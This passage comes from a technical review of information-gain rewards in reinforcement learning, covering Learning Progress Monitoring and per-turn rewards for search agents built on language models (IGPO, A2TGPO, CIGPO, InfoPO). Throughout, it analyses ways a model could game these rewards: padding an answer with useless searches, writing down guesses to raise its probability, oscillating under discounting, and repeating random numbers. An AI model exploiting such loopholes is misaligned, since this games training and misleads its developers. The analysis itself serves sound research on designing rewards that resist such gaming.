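where $I$ is the information gain and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the agent favours high task value. If two actions have the same task value and one offers 1 nat more information, the agent chooses it 2.7 times as often. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that information gain falls once the agent has collected it, but treat it as an ordinary reward, a simplification they say works very well in practice. The risk is that the agent plans to collect the same gain repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-off gain of 1 bit looks like 100 bits to an agent that expects to receive it at every step.

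### Rewarding a fall in error

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou, An and Du (2025) present in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoids posteriors and rewards improvement in a predictive model. One network predicts the next observation. A second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest training update. The reward is

$$r = \text{predicted old log error} - \text{actual new log error}.$$

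Once both networks have converged, the reward for pure noise averages zero, but it can be positive or negative on a single step because some random outcomes fall closer to the forecast than others.

Hou and colleagues prove a theorem that links this reward to information gain. It assumes that the probability of the data depends on the model's parameters only through the mean squared error, with $\log p(\text{data}\mid\theta) = -c\log \text{MSE}(\theta)$ plus a constant. It also takes the old error as an average over the prior, and the new error at the parameters that best fit the data. Then

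$$r \ge \frac{1}{c}\,D(\text{posterior}\,\|\,\text{prior}),$$

and the reward is zero when the information gain is zero. The converse also holds under a further condition on the likelihood.

Hou and colleagues describe the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality only sets a minimum, so the reward can be higher when the information gain is lower. With four equally likely parameter settings and $c=1$, errors of 1, 100, 100 and 100 give an information gain of 1.76 bits and a reward of 3.45. Errors of 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000 give an information gain of 1.00 bit and a reward of 4.61. Both cases satisfy the assumptions.

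The algorithm also departs from the theorem because its second network learns from the recorded errors of one earlier network rather than averaging over a prior. The formula can still reward forgetting. If the predictive network forgets a room while the agent is elsewhere, the agent isn't penalized for the rising error because it is not there, but it can earn reward for relearning the room when it returns.

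The noise tests are more encouraging. In one, an image of the digit 0 always led to the same image, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The LPM reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. AMA, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps and gave higher rewards for the random digits until then. EDT, which rewards observations unlike earlier ones in the episode, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout the test.

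Hou and colleagues then tested exploration in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. LPM agents reached an average of 1,434 states when the maze had a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when an idle action displayed random photographs. LPM had the best results in both noisy versions, while EDT was narrowly best without noise.

They also added a control to Mountain Car that froze the car and showed the agent random observations. The table shows the percentage of position-and-speed combinations that agents visited, as a mean and standard deviation over five runs.

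| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| AMA | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 |
| Prediction error in features the agent controls | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

Noise hurt LPM least, but its six-point lead over the ensemble is too small to be reliable, given that there were only five runs and they varied so much. Without noise, the ensemble explored considerably more. The much larger fall in the last row comes from the same problem as the television with a remote control.

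On Atari games, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million. Together, the tests are evidence that LPM works as a noise-resistant bonus, but not that it measures information.

### Rewarding a language model for each turn

Researchers have recently applied information-gain rewards to language models that search for information over several turns before answering a question. The usual training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the only reward is for the final answer and every attempt fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

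*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), adds a reward after each search. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer after turn $t$, averaged over the answer's tokens, the word fragments that the model processes. The reward is $\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}$, and over the $T-1$ turns before the answer

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1})=\ell_{T-1}-\ell_0.$$

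The total reward depends only on the model's initial and final probabilities for the right answer, because each reward is the change in a potential. If the probability of a one-token answer rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the model receives 3 bits in total, whether it takes one search or three. The model gets no reward for a search that doesn't change the probability, and if it forgets something, it loses as much reward as it gains by relearning it. This holds on every run and for any model, however badly it reasons. Exploring agents usually can't be rewarded this way, because the designer has to know the right answer during training.

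The guarantee applies only to the model's probability, which can rise without new evidence. In this method $\ell_t$ depends on everything in the attempt so far, including the model's own reasoning, so a lucky guess written down before a useless search can raise the probability and earn reward.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven question sets. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 100, for word overlap with the correct answer for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

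| Reward | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

They conclude from the middle row that the reward isn't subject to reward hacking, in which models earn reward in unintended ways. The scores show that training on the information reward alone didn't collapse. But they don't show whether models added useless turns or split their searches, because an agent can do both and still answer correctly.

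Wang and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning contains real information. They took questions that models trained with and without the information reward had both answered correctly, removed the final answers, and asked another language model to infer them from the reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter models, it inferred the answer in 92.0% of attempts when the reasoning came from the model trained with the reward and 89.0% when it came from the model trained without it.

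### What discounting and normalisation undo

The cancellation requires an undiscounted sum. With $\gamma=0.9$, a model that raises $\ell$ by 1 and lowers it by 1 on the next turn receives $1-0.9=0.1$, so it can gain reward by going back and forth. Wang and colleagues avoid this by setting $\gamma=1$. *TIPS* instead uses potential-based shaping, which works with any discount, and takes the probabilities from a separate teacher model. It improves the word-overlap score of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13.6% relative to PPO, a standard training algorithm.

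Normalisation is harder to avoid. Before adding up the rewards, Wang and colleagues subtract the group's mean $\mu$ from each one and divide by the group's standard deviation $s$. In their best-performing version, which normalises information rewards separately from answer rewards, an attempt with $m$ searches has a normalised total of

$$\frac{(\ell_{T-1}-\ell_0)-m\mu}{s}.$$

The total now depends on the number of turns. An extra search with no effect changes it by $-\mu/s$, which is a penalty if searches help on average and a reward if they hurt. The table shows this for groups of two attempts with equal raw totals.

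| Gains in attempt A | Gains in attempt B | Raw total of each | Normalised total, A | Normalised total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | +2.12 | −2.12 |
| −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 | −3 | −2.12 | +2.12 |

In the first two rows, training favours the attempt with fewer searches. In the last row, the searches have misled the model, and training favours the attempt with three extra, useless searches. Dividing by $s$ also weakens noise indifference, because if every search in a group is uninformative and the probabilities change by only a thousandth, normalisation enlarges those changes to the same scale as real gains.

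Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) identify related problems in *A$^2$TGPO*. Early searches start with little evidence, and a search that finds a good document leaves less for later searches to add, so judging every turn against the same average is unfair. Their method compares each search only with searches at the same turn in other attempts, then adds up the normalised gains and divides the total by the square root of the number of gains. Across seven question sets, it beats existing training methods by 1.75 points on questions that need several linked facts and by 1.69 points on simpler ones.

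The new formula still depends on the number of turns. Two searches with normalised gains of 1 each give $2/\sqrt2=1.41$. If the model adds two more searches at turns no other attempt reaches, their gains count as zero and the total falls to $2/\sqrt4=1$. The same padding raises the total of a bad attempt, with two gains of −1, from −1.41 to −1.

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) credits each search only with its own gain, which removes the sum. This also removes credit for preparation, such as a search that reveals nothing itself but makes the next one possible. The gains are computed with a frozen copy of the model that is given only the question and the documents. The model being trained therefore cannot raise its gains by writing down guesses, and the scale of the gains does not shift during training.

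Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter model to choose from a fixed set of documents in at most three turns. With a reward for the final answer only, its word-overlap score reached 0.430, then collapsed to zero as every answer broke the required format. With information rewards, the score rose to 0.518. Dou attributes the difference to the information rewards keeping attempts in a group from all scoring the same. If that is right, the rewards can help without measuring information accurately. In the second half of training, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0% while the overlap score kept rising.

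*StepSearch* (2025) combines information gain with a penalty for redundant searches, which discourages padding directly. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the rise in the answer's probability to decide which partly finished attempts to continue, and *IG-Search* (2026) uses each search step's gain to adjust how strongly training reinforces that step.

### Which answer counts

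Every reward based on the correct answer depends on how the designer wrote that answer down. Wang and colleagues examined the training question "Who is the author of Childhood?", which has several valid answers. The model received a reward of −0.81 for finding that Nathalie Sarraute had written a book with that title, because the designated answer was a different author. This violates partition invariance, since the reward treats one acceptable answer as the truth and the rest as errors. Their method scored below GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, which they attribute mainly to ambiguous questions like this one.

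*InfoPO* (2026) computes its information reward without a designated answer. It compares the probability of the model's next action with and without the feedback the model has just received. On average, this reward is the mutual information between the feedback and the action. The paper proves that success requires a minimum total of this information, but reaching that minimum doesn't guarantee success. A model that asks for a random number from 1 to 8 and then repeats it earns 3 bits per turn while learning nothing about the task, so the reward violates noise indifference. To keep the model on task, *InfoPO* combines the information reward with one for the outcome.
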